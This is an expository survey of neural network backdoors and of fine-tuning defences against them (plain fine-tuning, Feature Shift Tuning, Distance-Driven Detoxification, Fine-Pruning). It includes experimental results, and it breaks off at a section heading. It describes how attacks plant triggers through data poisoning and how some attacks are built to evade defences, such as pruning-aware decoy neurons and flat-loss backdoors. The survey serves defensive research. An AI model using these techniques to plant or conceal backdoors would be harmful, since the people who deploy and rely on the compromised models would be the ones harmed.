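# Fine-tuning defences against neural network backdoors and the clean data they need

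## Backdoors, triggers and the defender's position

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network then gives whatever answer the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored face recognition system might let in anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. On inputs without the trigger, the network performs about as well as others of its kind, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, mostly on image classifiers. Many of the remedies, known as fine-tuning defences, train the suspect network a little more on data the defender trusts, until the trigger stops working.

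### How a backdoor gets in

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its answers on a training set match the labels. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing little in this process. Their simplest target was a classifier that read 99.5% of clean digits correctly from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and, in each copy, lit up one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the real images. They gave the copies a false label of the attacker's choice, added them to the training set, and trained the network again.

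The network learned the digits and the trigger together. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not receive the false label. The attack worked even when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data.

After handwritten digits, a toy problem, Gu and colleagues attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. They also put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

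Data poisoning can plant a backdoor without any access to the model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 clean ones gave the attacker a success rate above 90%. The poisoned images made up less than 0.01% of the data and would be hard to find in a training set scraped from the web.

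An attacker who runs the training has more freedom. Many users pay a third party to train their models, and that party can alter the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or train the network and the trigger together. An attacker who holds a finished model can also edit its weights directly. Gu and colleagues did this to strengthen a backdoor that had to survive a change of task, as when a user might download the backdoored US sign network and retrain it on clean Swedish signs. After retraining, the network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of triggered ones. They then took the neurons in the US network that fired only for the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. The Swedish network built from this version correctly classified 68.3% of clean signs and 45.1% of triggered ones.

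The backdoor still worked after retraining on clean data, but the imagined user retrained only the last few layers, and the neurons that detected the trigger were in an earlier one. A fine-tuning defence that updates the whole network can change those neurons, although it may not change them much.

### The attack families

Later attacks mostly vary the trigger, or the way poisoned examples carry their labels. A handful of them turn up in nearly every test of a defence:

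- Patch attacks, with BadNets as the standard case, stamp the same small, visible pattern on every poisoned image.
- Overlay attacks spread a faint pattern over the whole image. Blended, the attack from Chen and colleagues, replaces an image $x$ with $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$, where $t$ is the pattern and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it shows.
- Warp attacks add nothing to the image and bend it slightly instead, as Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, proposed.
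- Sample-specific attacks use a different trigger for each image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (SSBA for short), hide a short string in each image as invisible noise. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network that draws a fresh trigger for every input.
- Clean-label attacks alter the poisoned images but leave their labels correct. The two that recur are Label-Consistent, from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, and Narcissus, from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*.

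The attacks also differ in the access they require. Anyone who can add images to a training set can mount BadNets, Blended, SSBA or the clean-label attacks, but WaNet and Input-Aware, in their original form, require control of the training run. Nguyen and Tran found that a network trained in the ordinary way on warped images learned pixel-level artefacts rather than the warp, which made the backdoor easy to detect. They therefore also trained the network on some images with other, random warps and the correct labels, so that only the secret warp would trigger the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.55% of images with the secret warp to the attacker's class.

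Sample-specific triggers were designed to counter early defences, many of which searched for a single pattern that would push any image into one class, a method now known as trigger inversion. Li and colleagues argue that this search works only if every poisoned image carries the same trigger. Input-Aware also trains the network to ignore a trigger made for a different image. On CIFAR-10, the network still classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried such a trigger.

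Clean-label attacks are designed to evade a different defence, inspection of the training data. A truck labelled "bird" looks suspicious, but a bird with a patch in the corner of the image and the label "bird" does not. To show that mislabelled poisoned images are poorly hidden, Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 clean examples and ran it over 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the 300 or so with the highest loss.

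Putting the trigger only on correctly labelled images doesn't work, because the network can already recognise a bird without the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore first made the poisoned images harder to classify, by adding small perturbations or by blending in features of another class. Zeng and colleagues instead designed the trigger to resemble the features of the target class. Their attacker needs only examples from that class and some loosely related public images. When they altered 0.05% of the Tiny-ImageNet training data, the network assigned 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks using the same proportion of altered data.

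### Measuring attack and defence

That dose is the poisoning rate: the number of altered training examples divided by the size of the training set. Two other numbers describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues define it exactly, for a classifier $f$, a function $T$ that adds the trigger, and a target label $y_{\text{target}}$:

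$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

The condition on the right leaves out images that already belong to the target class, which changes the numbers.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class. In this example, the attacker's target is "airplane" and the model's results are invented. Before the defence, the model classifies 9,350 clean images correctly, so clean accuracy is 93.5%. To measure ASR, the tester sets aside the 1,000 real airplanes and adds the trigger to the other 9,000 images. The model classifies 8,910 of these as airplanes, so ASR is 99%. After the defence, the model classifies 9,200 clean images correctly and 270 of the triggered images as airplanes, so clean accuracy falls to 92.0% and ASR to 3%.

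If the tester had kept the real airplanes in the test set, even a perfectly repaired model would have shown an ASR of about 10%, because it would have correctly recognised them as airplanes. Even without them, the ASR is unlikely to be exactly zero, because a model that never had a backdoor also occasionally mistakes a bird for an airplane.

A low ASR means that the model rarely classifies triggered images as airplanes, but it may still assign them to other wrong classes. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. If the repaired model in the example classifies 7,920 of the 9,000 triggered images correctly, its robust accuracy is 88%, and another 9% of the images go to wrong classes other than airplane.

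The benchmark also has a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate. It is the drop in ASR minus the drop in clean accuracy, plus one, all divided by two. A rise in either counts as no drop. In the example, the score is (0.96 − 0.015 + 1) / 2, or about 0.97. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a score near 0.5 indicates little or no net benefit.

### What the defender has to work with

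Tests of fine-tuning defences mostly assume that the defender has received a finished model and can read and change its weights. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), one of several recent papers that describe this position, distinguishes the recipient of a model from a trainer, who has the training data and controls the whole process. The recipient often has no training data, because whoever trained the model kept it. The recipient also doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out.

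Some studies assume an easier setting for the defender. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which studies language models, withholds the training data but assumes that the defender knows the trigger. The defender can then build triggered prompts and observe how the model responds. Results from that setting don't carry over to a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

The usual defender has a clean set, a small collection of examples they trust to be free of poison. It is too small to train a new model from scratch, an assumption that *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states outright. In the BackdoorBench tests, the basic fine-tuning defences get 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

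The defender uses this set for fine-tuning, which means further training a finished network from its existing weights instead of random ones, usually with smaller updates. Fine-tuning takes far less time than training from scratch. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned the AlexNet network within an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

It is fairly realistic to assume that a customer who outsources training has a clean set. Such a customer needs some held-out data anyway to check that the product works, and the attacker never sees it. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may have to collect and check the examples themselves, and checking by eye catches wrong labels but not clean-label poison.

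A real defender also can't measure ASR, because that requires the trigger, which researchers have only because they planted the backdoor themselves. Liu and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to disable backdoors by pruning, which meant deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The backdoor stopped working after enough deletions, but a defender cannot tell when this happens. The researchers therefore relied on clean accuracy alone and stopped pruning once it had dropped by more than 4%. Researchers who choose settings by looking at ASR are using information that a real defender would not have.

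### Why removal is often the only option left

Besides removing a backdoor from a finished model, a defender can act earlier or later. Before training, the defender can search the data for poisoned examples and remove them, much as Turner and colleagues did with their small classifier. During training, the defender can use a procedure that separates suspicious examples from the rest. Once the model is in use, the defender can screen each input for a trigger. STRIP, a well-known screening method, overlays other images on the input and checks whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the input probably contains a trigger.

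Someone who has downloaded a model can't use defences from the first two stages, because filtering needs the training data and robust training needs control of the training run, both of which the supplier had. Nguyen and Tran excluded training-stage defences from their tests of Input-Aware for this reason. The user can still screen inputs, but screening leaves the backdoor in place and has to work on every query for as long as the model is in use. The screening method STRIP also relies on the trigger working when the image around it changes, and Input-Aware triggers are designed to stop working when that happens.

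The user could instead reject the model and train another. But *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) notes that large models are trained once and reused many times because they are expensive to train. Choosing carefully among published models helps less than users might hope. When Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained image models, they found a model whose published checksum (a fingerprint of the file) didn't match the download. None of the model's 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch.

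Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers they surveyed covered defences applied after training. They think this neglects earlier, more effective stages, since the attack has already succeeded by then. That criticism is fair for developers who train their own models, but someone who downloads a model has only the weights and a few thousand clean examples, and the obvious thing to try is more training.

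## Plain fine-tuning: when it removes a backdoor and when it fails

In plain fine-tuning, the simplest form of further training, the defender continues training the suspect network on the clean set with the usual classification loss. This sometimes removes the backdoor within one pass over the data, but in other cases a hundred passes barely affect it.

### Why it can work, and why nothing guarantees it

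Each training step computes the loss on a small batch of clean images, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

A network responds to a trigger largely through weights that it also uses for clean images. For example, a neuron that detects a yellow square probably also responds a little to yellow cars. When fine-tuning changes that neuron to suit the clean images, it also changes the network's response to triggered ones. During the original training, any change that weakened the trigger would have raised the loss on the poisoned examples, and later steps would have reversed it. The clean set has no poisoned examples, so these changes can accumulate until the trigger stops working.

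But minimising the clean loss doesn't favour that outcome. No clean image contains the trigger, so a network with a backdoor can have the same clean loss as one without. If a neuron fires only for the trigger, like those in the backdoored US sign network, the clean loss doesn't depend on its weights, and plain fine-tuning leaves them unchanged apart from any weight decay (a routine shrinking of all weights). *BAN* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, says that standard fine-tuning fails because clean data doesn't activate the backdoor.

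Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write out the objective that a defender would ideally use:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x+\Delta), \hat{y})\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, $\Delta$ is the trigger, $\hat{y}$ is the attacker's target label, and the averages run over the clean set. The first term is the clean loss, and the second is the backdoor loss, which is low when the network assigns triggered images to the attacker's class. Because of the minus sign, minimising the whole expression raises the backdoor loss. Plain fine-tuning minimises only the first term, because computing the second requires knowing $\Delta$ and $\hat{y}$.

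In one idealised case, the first term is enough. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) analyses models whose loss is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. It treats the backdoored weights as the minimum of a mixed loss, $\rho L_p + (1-\rho)L_c$, where $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, $L_p$ is the loss on poisoned examples and $L_c$ is the loss on clean ones. This minimum differs from the minimum of $L_c$ alone. Because $L_c$ has only one minimum, training on clean data moves the weights to it. According to the paper's theorem, the number of steps this takes grows with the poisoning rate.

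The loss of a deep network has many low points, unlike a bowl-shaped loss, and a backdoored network may already be at one of them. Li and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on a small image network with 10% poisoning, which they updated 15 times on clean data. Each batch of new data differed slightly from the last, with rotated digits for MNIST and shifted colours for CIFAR-10. The ASR of BadNets, Blended and WaNet fell gradually over the updates, and it fell faster when the data changed more between updates. This fits the account above, since training moves the weights more when the data is unfamiliar. The results fit the theorem's prediction about poisoning rates less well, because beyond a certain point, backdoors from heavier poisoning disappeared sooner.

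### Larger steps

If fine-tuning disables the trigger only as a side effect of changing the weights, an obvious remedy is to change them more. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three settings.

In the first setting, the user downloads a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into features, and builds a classifier for a new task on top of it. Attacks of this type usually assume that the user trains only the new classifier. Sha and colleagues trained the whole network instead. For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to another image set, STL10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% when they trained only the classifier and 12.7% after one epoch (one pass over the data) of training the whole network. The user would have done this training anyway, so the defence requires no extra work.

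The second setting is ordinary transfer learning, where the user downloads a complete classifier, replaces its last layer and retrains it on another task. For a BadNets model moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning cut the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs. But relying on ordinary adaptation is risky outside image classification. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a speech backdoor that responds to one person's voice. Clean fine-tuning removed it from the speech recogniser Whisper-medium, but in a multimodal set-up it only cut the average success rate from 46.5% to 32.5%.

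In the third setting, which is the hardest and the usual one in this field, the user wants the model for the task it already does. Plain fine-tuning at the original learning rate did badly here. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the Blended attack still had an ASR of 97.8%.

Sha and colleagues then varied the learning rate. At 0.0001 the backdoors stayed, at 0.001 they faded over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 they were gone after one epoch, but clean accuracy fell at the higher rates. Their remedy, super-fine-tuning, alternates between high rates, meant to remove the backdoor, and low rates, meant to restore or preserve clean accuracy. The learning rate rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1, drops back to 0.0003, and repeats this cycle for about ten epochs. After that it cycles between 0.0003 and 0.001.

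With this schedule, the ASR of Blended in the third setting fell from 99.7% to 8.2%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. In the transfer setting, the ASR of BadNets fell to 9.6% within three epochs. A working ten-class model puts about 10% of images in any one class.

The paper's title overstates these results. In the third setting's main experiments, the defender had a clean copy of the entire training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. Someone with that much clean data could train a new model instead. The method still worked with 20% of the data, but with 10% the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 was 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 largely fixed this but lowered clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 88.1% for the Blended model on CIFAR-10. The attacks all used a poisoning rate of 10%, which matters a great deal.

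Other experiments also find that a higher learning rate helps fine-tuning remove backdoors. In experiments with repeated updates, Li and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5. The backdoors then did not survive even one update, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60% instead of 92%. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and fell back to zero removed most backdoors just as fast and kept accuracy at 91%. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports that clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor best when the learning rate is so large that clean accuracy drops to nearly zero in the first epoch or two and then recovers, which resembles partly retraining the model.

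How well accuracy recovers depends on the amount of clean data, so the usable range of learning rates can be narrow. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities Based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several rates in the fine-tuning stage of their own defence, with 5% of the training data as the clean set. A rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but failed against Blended and LF, an attack whose faint overlay avoids the high-frequency traces that other triggers leave. A rate of 0.1 badly damaged clean accuracy, and their default of 0.01 was the best compromise.

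### Low poisoning rates

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that a backdoor planted with only a few poisoned images is hard to remove by plain fine-tuning. They trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and Label-Consistent. The poisoning rates were 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%, except that Label-Consistent can't go above 10%, because it poisons only images of the target class, which make up a tenth of the data. The clean set was 2% of the training data, or 1,000 images, which they had kept out of the backdoored model's training.

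Min and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with linear probing. Both methods start from a network with two parts. The feature extractor $\phi(\theta; x)$, with weights $\theta$, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features. The linear classifier, which is the last layer, multiplies the features by its weights $w$ to get a score for each class. Plain fine-tuning updates both $\theta$ and $w$, while linear probing freezes $\theta$ and updates only $w$. The researchers tried three learning rates for each method and concentrated on results with clean accuracy around 92%, because removing a backdoor is easy if the model is allowed to become useless.

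At poisoning rates of 10% and above (5% for Label-Consistent), both methods worked. Linear probing, which takes less compute, pushed the ASR below 5% on all four attacks and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower rates, both failed. Over the eight cases with 1% or 0.5% poisoning, the average ASR was 89.9% without any defence, 74.4% after plain fine-tuning and 90.9% after linear probing. The average overstates how well plain fine-tuning worked, because a good part of the drop comes from SSBA, which was already weak at these rates. For BadNets, the ASR stayed above 99%.

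The same pattern appeared with two larger networks and with GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. More recent results in *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also hint at it. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 11 runs with BackdoorBench's set-up, which uses a 10% poisoning rate, but in only one of eight runs with the paper's own set-up, which uses 5%. The two set-ups also use different networks, so the poisoning rate may not fully explain the difference.

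To see why a backdoor is harder to remove when less of the training data is poisoned, Min and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the features of a model backdoored with the Blended attack. t-SNE reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from the real images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together. If the triggered images have their own cluster, the last layer can stop assigning that cluster to the target class without changing how it classifies the real images. But if triggered images of cars have the same features as real airplanes, no change to the last layer can separate them, so the feature extractor has to change.

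This explanation of why linear probing fails at low poisoning rates is sensible, but it explains less fully why the method succeeds at high ones. When poisoned inputs form a separate cluster, the last layer could stop responding to the trigger without raising the clean loss, but minimising that loss still doesn't directly push it to do so.

Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation. In BackdoorBench, a model trained with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the clean set correctly before any fine-tuning, compared with 92% for a model trained with 10% poisoning. The first model had little left to learn from the clean set, so fine-tuning changed its neurons much less. This fits the idea that backdoors fade when fine-tuning moves the weights, but it can't explain every failure. Such networks reach only about 94% on new images, so the model that scored 99% had presumably seen the clean set during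 training. Min and colleagues used images that their models hadn't seen, and fine-tuning still failed at low poisoning rates. Both effects could be real.

### Forcing the features to move

If tangled features are the problem, a defence that forces the features to change should work better. Min and colleagues tested this with two simple variants of fine-tuning, both of which start by replacing the classifier weights $w$ with random numbers. FT-init then trains the whole network. FE-tuning freezes the random classifier and trains only the feature extractor, which has to change its features to suit the new classifier. In their early tests, training only the feature extractor with the original classifier had not worked well enough, and they suspected that the old classifier kept the features from changing enough.

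The variants FE-tuning and FT-init both improved on plain fine-tuning. FE-tuning cut the average attack success rate (ASR) at low poisoning rates to 15.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 91.8%, from 94.7% without a defence. FT-init kept clean accuracy at 93.6% but left an average ASR of 52.6%.

Feature Shift Tuning, their main proposal, tries to get the benefits of both. It also starts from a random classifier and trains the whole network, but adds a term to the loss:

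$$\min_{\theta, w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_T}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)), y\right)\right] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle \quad \text{subject to } \|w\|_2 = C$$

The first part is the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal{L}$, averaged over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the clean set $\mathcal{D}_T$. In the second part, $w^{ori}$ is the classifier of the backdoored model, and the inner product $\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle$ is the sum of each new weight times the corresponding old one. The number $\alpha$ sets how much this term counts. The constraint fixes the norm (overall length) of $w$ at $C$, the norm of $w^{ori}$.

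Suppose the old classifier had two weights, (3, 4), which give it a norm of 5. Among new classifiers with the same norm, one with identical weights has an inner product of 25 with the old one, one at right angles to it, (−4, 3), has 0, and its exact opposite, (−3, −4), has −25. Minimising the extra term, which is this inner product, therefore turns the classifier away from its old direction. Without the constraint on the norm, the term could decrease without limit as the weights grew, and it would dominate the classification loss. The algorithm enforces the constraint by rescaling $w$ to length $C$ after every step.

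If only the classifier moved away from its old weights, it would no longer match the features and accuracy would fall, so the classification loss forces the feature extractor to change as well. Ideally, the defender would push the clean and triggered features apart directly, but that requires the trigger. Min and colleagues instead use the old classifier as a stand-in for the old features, since the two were trained to fit each other.

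The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for the low-rate cases with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from Min and colleagues' results.

| Attack, poisoning rate | No defence | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 79.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Blended, 1% | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
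| Blended, 0.5% | 92.5 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 49.8 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 21.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.2 | 51.7 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Label-Consistent, 1% | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 65.0 | 0.3 |
| Label-Consistent, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| Average ASR | 89.9 | 90.9 | 74.4 | 52.6 | 15.1 | 0.4 |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.7 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 |

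Feature Shift Tuning gets these results with only ten epochs and one extra term. Over a wider set of 19 cases on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates up to 5%, the average ASR was 0.52% and clean accuracy was 93.1%, about one point below the undefended models. These cases included Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep clean and triggered features from separating, and its ASR fell from 83.0% to 1.4%. Adaptive-Blend targets defences that look for separate clusters, though, so it doesn't test Feature Shift Tuning against an attacker who knows about that method.

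On Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger pretrained network, Swin, the average ASR fell to 0.19%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. That loss is too large to call slight, as Min and colleagues describe the accuracy loss in large models, although the other defences they tested lost at least four points. FT-init did nearly as well as the full method in this test, with an ASR of 1.9% and slightly better accuracy, so the extra term may matter less for some models than it appears to in the table.

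The method also needs some tuning. Min and colleagues report that results on CIFAR-10 are stable over a wide range of $\alpha$, but they set it to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for traffic signs and 0.001 for Tiny-ImageNet. On VGG19-BN, a network whose classifier has several layers, the defence failed when they applied it to the last layer alone, so they had to extend it to the whole classifier. A defender who can't measure ASR couldn't easily notice such a failure.

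### Moving away from the backdoored weights

The success of these variants doesn't prove that tangled features caused plain fine-tuning to fail. Using a random classifier and a term that pushes away from the old one also moves the weights far from their starting point, and that distance alone might explain the success. Wei and colleagues argue this, with evidence about the path that fine-tuning takes.

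They took models with four attacks (BadNets, WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA) and fine-tuned them on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line from the backdoored weights $\theta_{init}$ through the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{ft}$ and measured both losses along it:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{init} + t\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{init}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

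The path starts at the backdoored model ($t=0$) and reaches the fine-tuned one at $t=1$. Between the two, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. For the other attacks, the fine-tuned model was still in a region where the network does well on clean images and the trigger works. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning had moved the weights in the right direction but not far enough. When they continued past $t=1$, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR dropped, with little harm to the clean loss.

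They also give a short theoretical argument. If the backdoored weights are at a local minimum of the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$, then near that point the loss changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta_{init}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})^{T} H\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum the loss can't curve downwards, so the right-hand side is never negative, and it grows with the square of the distance. However, it can be zero. If the backdoor loss is flat in the direction that fine-tuning takes, moving further along it achieves nothing, at least as far as this approximation holds.

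Their remedy, Distance-Driven Detoxification, looks for weights as far as possible from the backdoored ones that still do well enough on the clean set:

$$\min_{\theta:\,\theta_s \in \mathcal{S}}\; -d(\theta_s, \theta_{init,s}) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta) - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\theta_s$ is a chosen subset of the weights, in practice those of the linear layers, and $d$ is their distance from their original values $\theta_{init,s}$. The clean loss $\mathcal{L}_{cl}$ adds a penalty only when it exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, set to 0.1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The set $\mathcal{S}$ keeps the norm of the chosen weights fixed. Without this constraint, the defence could increase $d$ by scaling all the weights up, which wouldn't change any predictions. Measuring distance on a few layers instead of the whole network limits overfitting to a small clean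 set.

This is closer to Feature Shift Tuning than it looks. If $w$ and $w^{ori}$ both have norm $C$, then

$$\|w - w^{ori}\|^2 = 2C^2 - 2\langle w, w^{ori}\rangle$$

so the classifier with the largest distance from the old one is also the one with the smallest inner product. When both methods act on the same final layer, they push it in the same direction. They differ in how they get there: Feature Shift Tuning starts from a random classifier and always counts the clean loss, while Distance-Driven Detoxification starts from the existing weights and stops counting the clean loss once it is low enough. Two groups with different explanations arrived at nearly the same remedy, which means that its success can't tell the explanations apart.

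Wei and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning and Distance-Driven Detoxification on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and a clean set of 5% of the training data. Plain fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets to 1.5% but left SSBA at 74.8% and Blended at 96.1%. The Blended result contradicts Min and colleagues, who found that plain fine-tuning could remove Blended at this poisoning rate. Later benchmark runs mostly agree with Wei and colleagues. Distance-Driven Detoxification cut the ASR of Blended to 0.2%, with clean accuracy at 92.3%, about one percentage point below the undefended model. With 1% poisoning, the ASR of BadNets, Blended and LF stayed below 1.5%.

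They also tested an attack designed to exploit the weak spot in the theory. The attacker trains the backdoored model so that its loss is flat around the final weights, which should let the backdoor survive small changes to them. Against the flattest version of BadNets, the attack success rate was 71.2% after plain fine-tuning and 1.2% after Distance-Driven Detoxification.

The choice of $\lambda$ is more worrying. With the paper's setting of 10, the defended Blended model had a clean accuracy of 92.3% and an ASR of 0.2%. With $\lambda$ at 40, accuracy rose to 92.8% and the ASR to 23.4%, so a defender who could see only the accuracy would have picked the model with the higher ASR.

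## Methods that aim the extra training at the backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still aim the extra training at the backdoor by guessing which neurons or weights carry it, or by searching for an input pattern that acts like the trigger. The main methods date from 2018 to 2024. Their original results come mostly from small image classifiers and the attacks of the time, so they don't show how well the methods would work today.

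### Fine-Pruning

The oldest of these methods builds on the finding that some neurons in a backdoored network fire only when the input contains the trigger. Liu and colleagues deleted those neurons, then fine-tuned the network.

The defender runs the clean set through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans an image for local patterns). They then delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and check clean accuracy after each deletion. The first deletions have no effect, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Further deletions disable the backdoor. The defender stops when accuracy drops, which happens once the deletions reach neurons the network uses for clean inputs. Pruning alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to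 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on a traffic sign detector.

But an attacker who expects pruning can get around it, as Liu and colleagues showed by building such an attack. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its quiet neurons, and trains the remaining ones on poisoned data, which forces the backdoor to share neurons with the ordinary task. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered so that they stay inactive on clean inputs. A defender who prunes will delete these decoys first. On the face recogniser, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled this backdoor.

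Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, since it barely changes neurons that are silent on clean inputs. A backdoor in quiet neurons therefore tends to survive fine-tuning, and a backdoor in shared neurons survives pruning. Fine-Pruning covers both cases, as the ASRs (in per cent) from Liu and colleagues show:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
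| Face recognition | Pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech recognition | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech recognition | Pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counted as a success for that attacker.

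Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation for why the method works. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested the two stages separately on CIFAR-10. After pruning alone, the Blended attack still had an ASR of 99.3%, while clean accuracy had dropped from 93.4% to 81.3%. Fine-tuning the pruned network then reduced the ASR to 8.3%, whereas fine-tuning without pruning left it at 82.2%. So pruning hadn't deleted the backdoor in this case. It may have helped by damaging the network, which raised the loss on clean data and so made fine-tuning change the weights more.

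This effect isn't dependable. Wei, Zhang and colleagues' *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) reports another set of runs with the same benchmark's settings, in which Fine-Pruning left the Blended attack's success rate at 99.3%. Liu and colleagues also admit they have no guarantee against an attacker who supplies weights close to a minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor still works.

### Neural Attention Distillation

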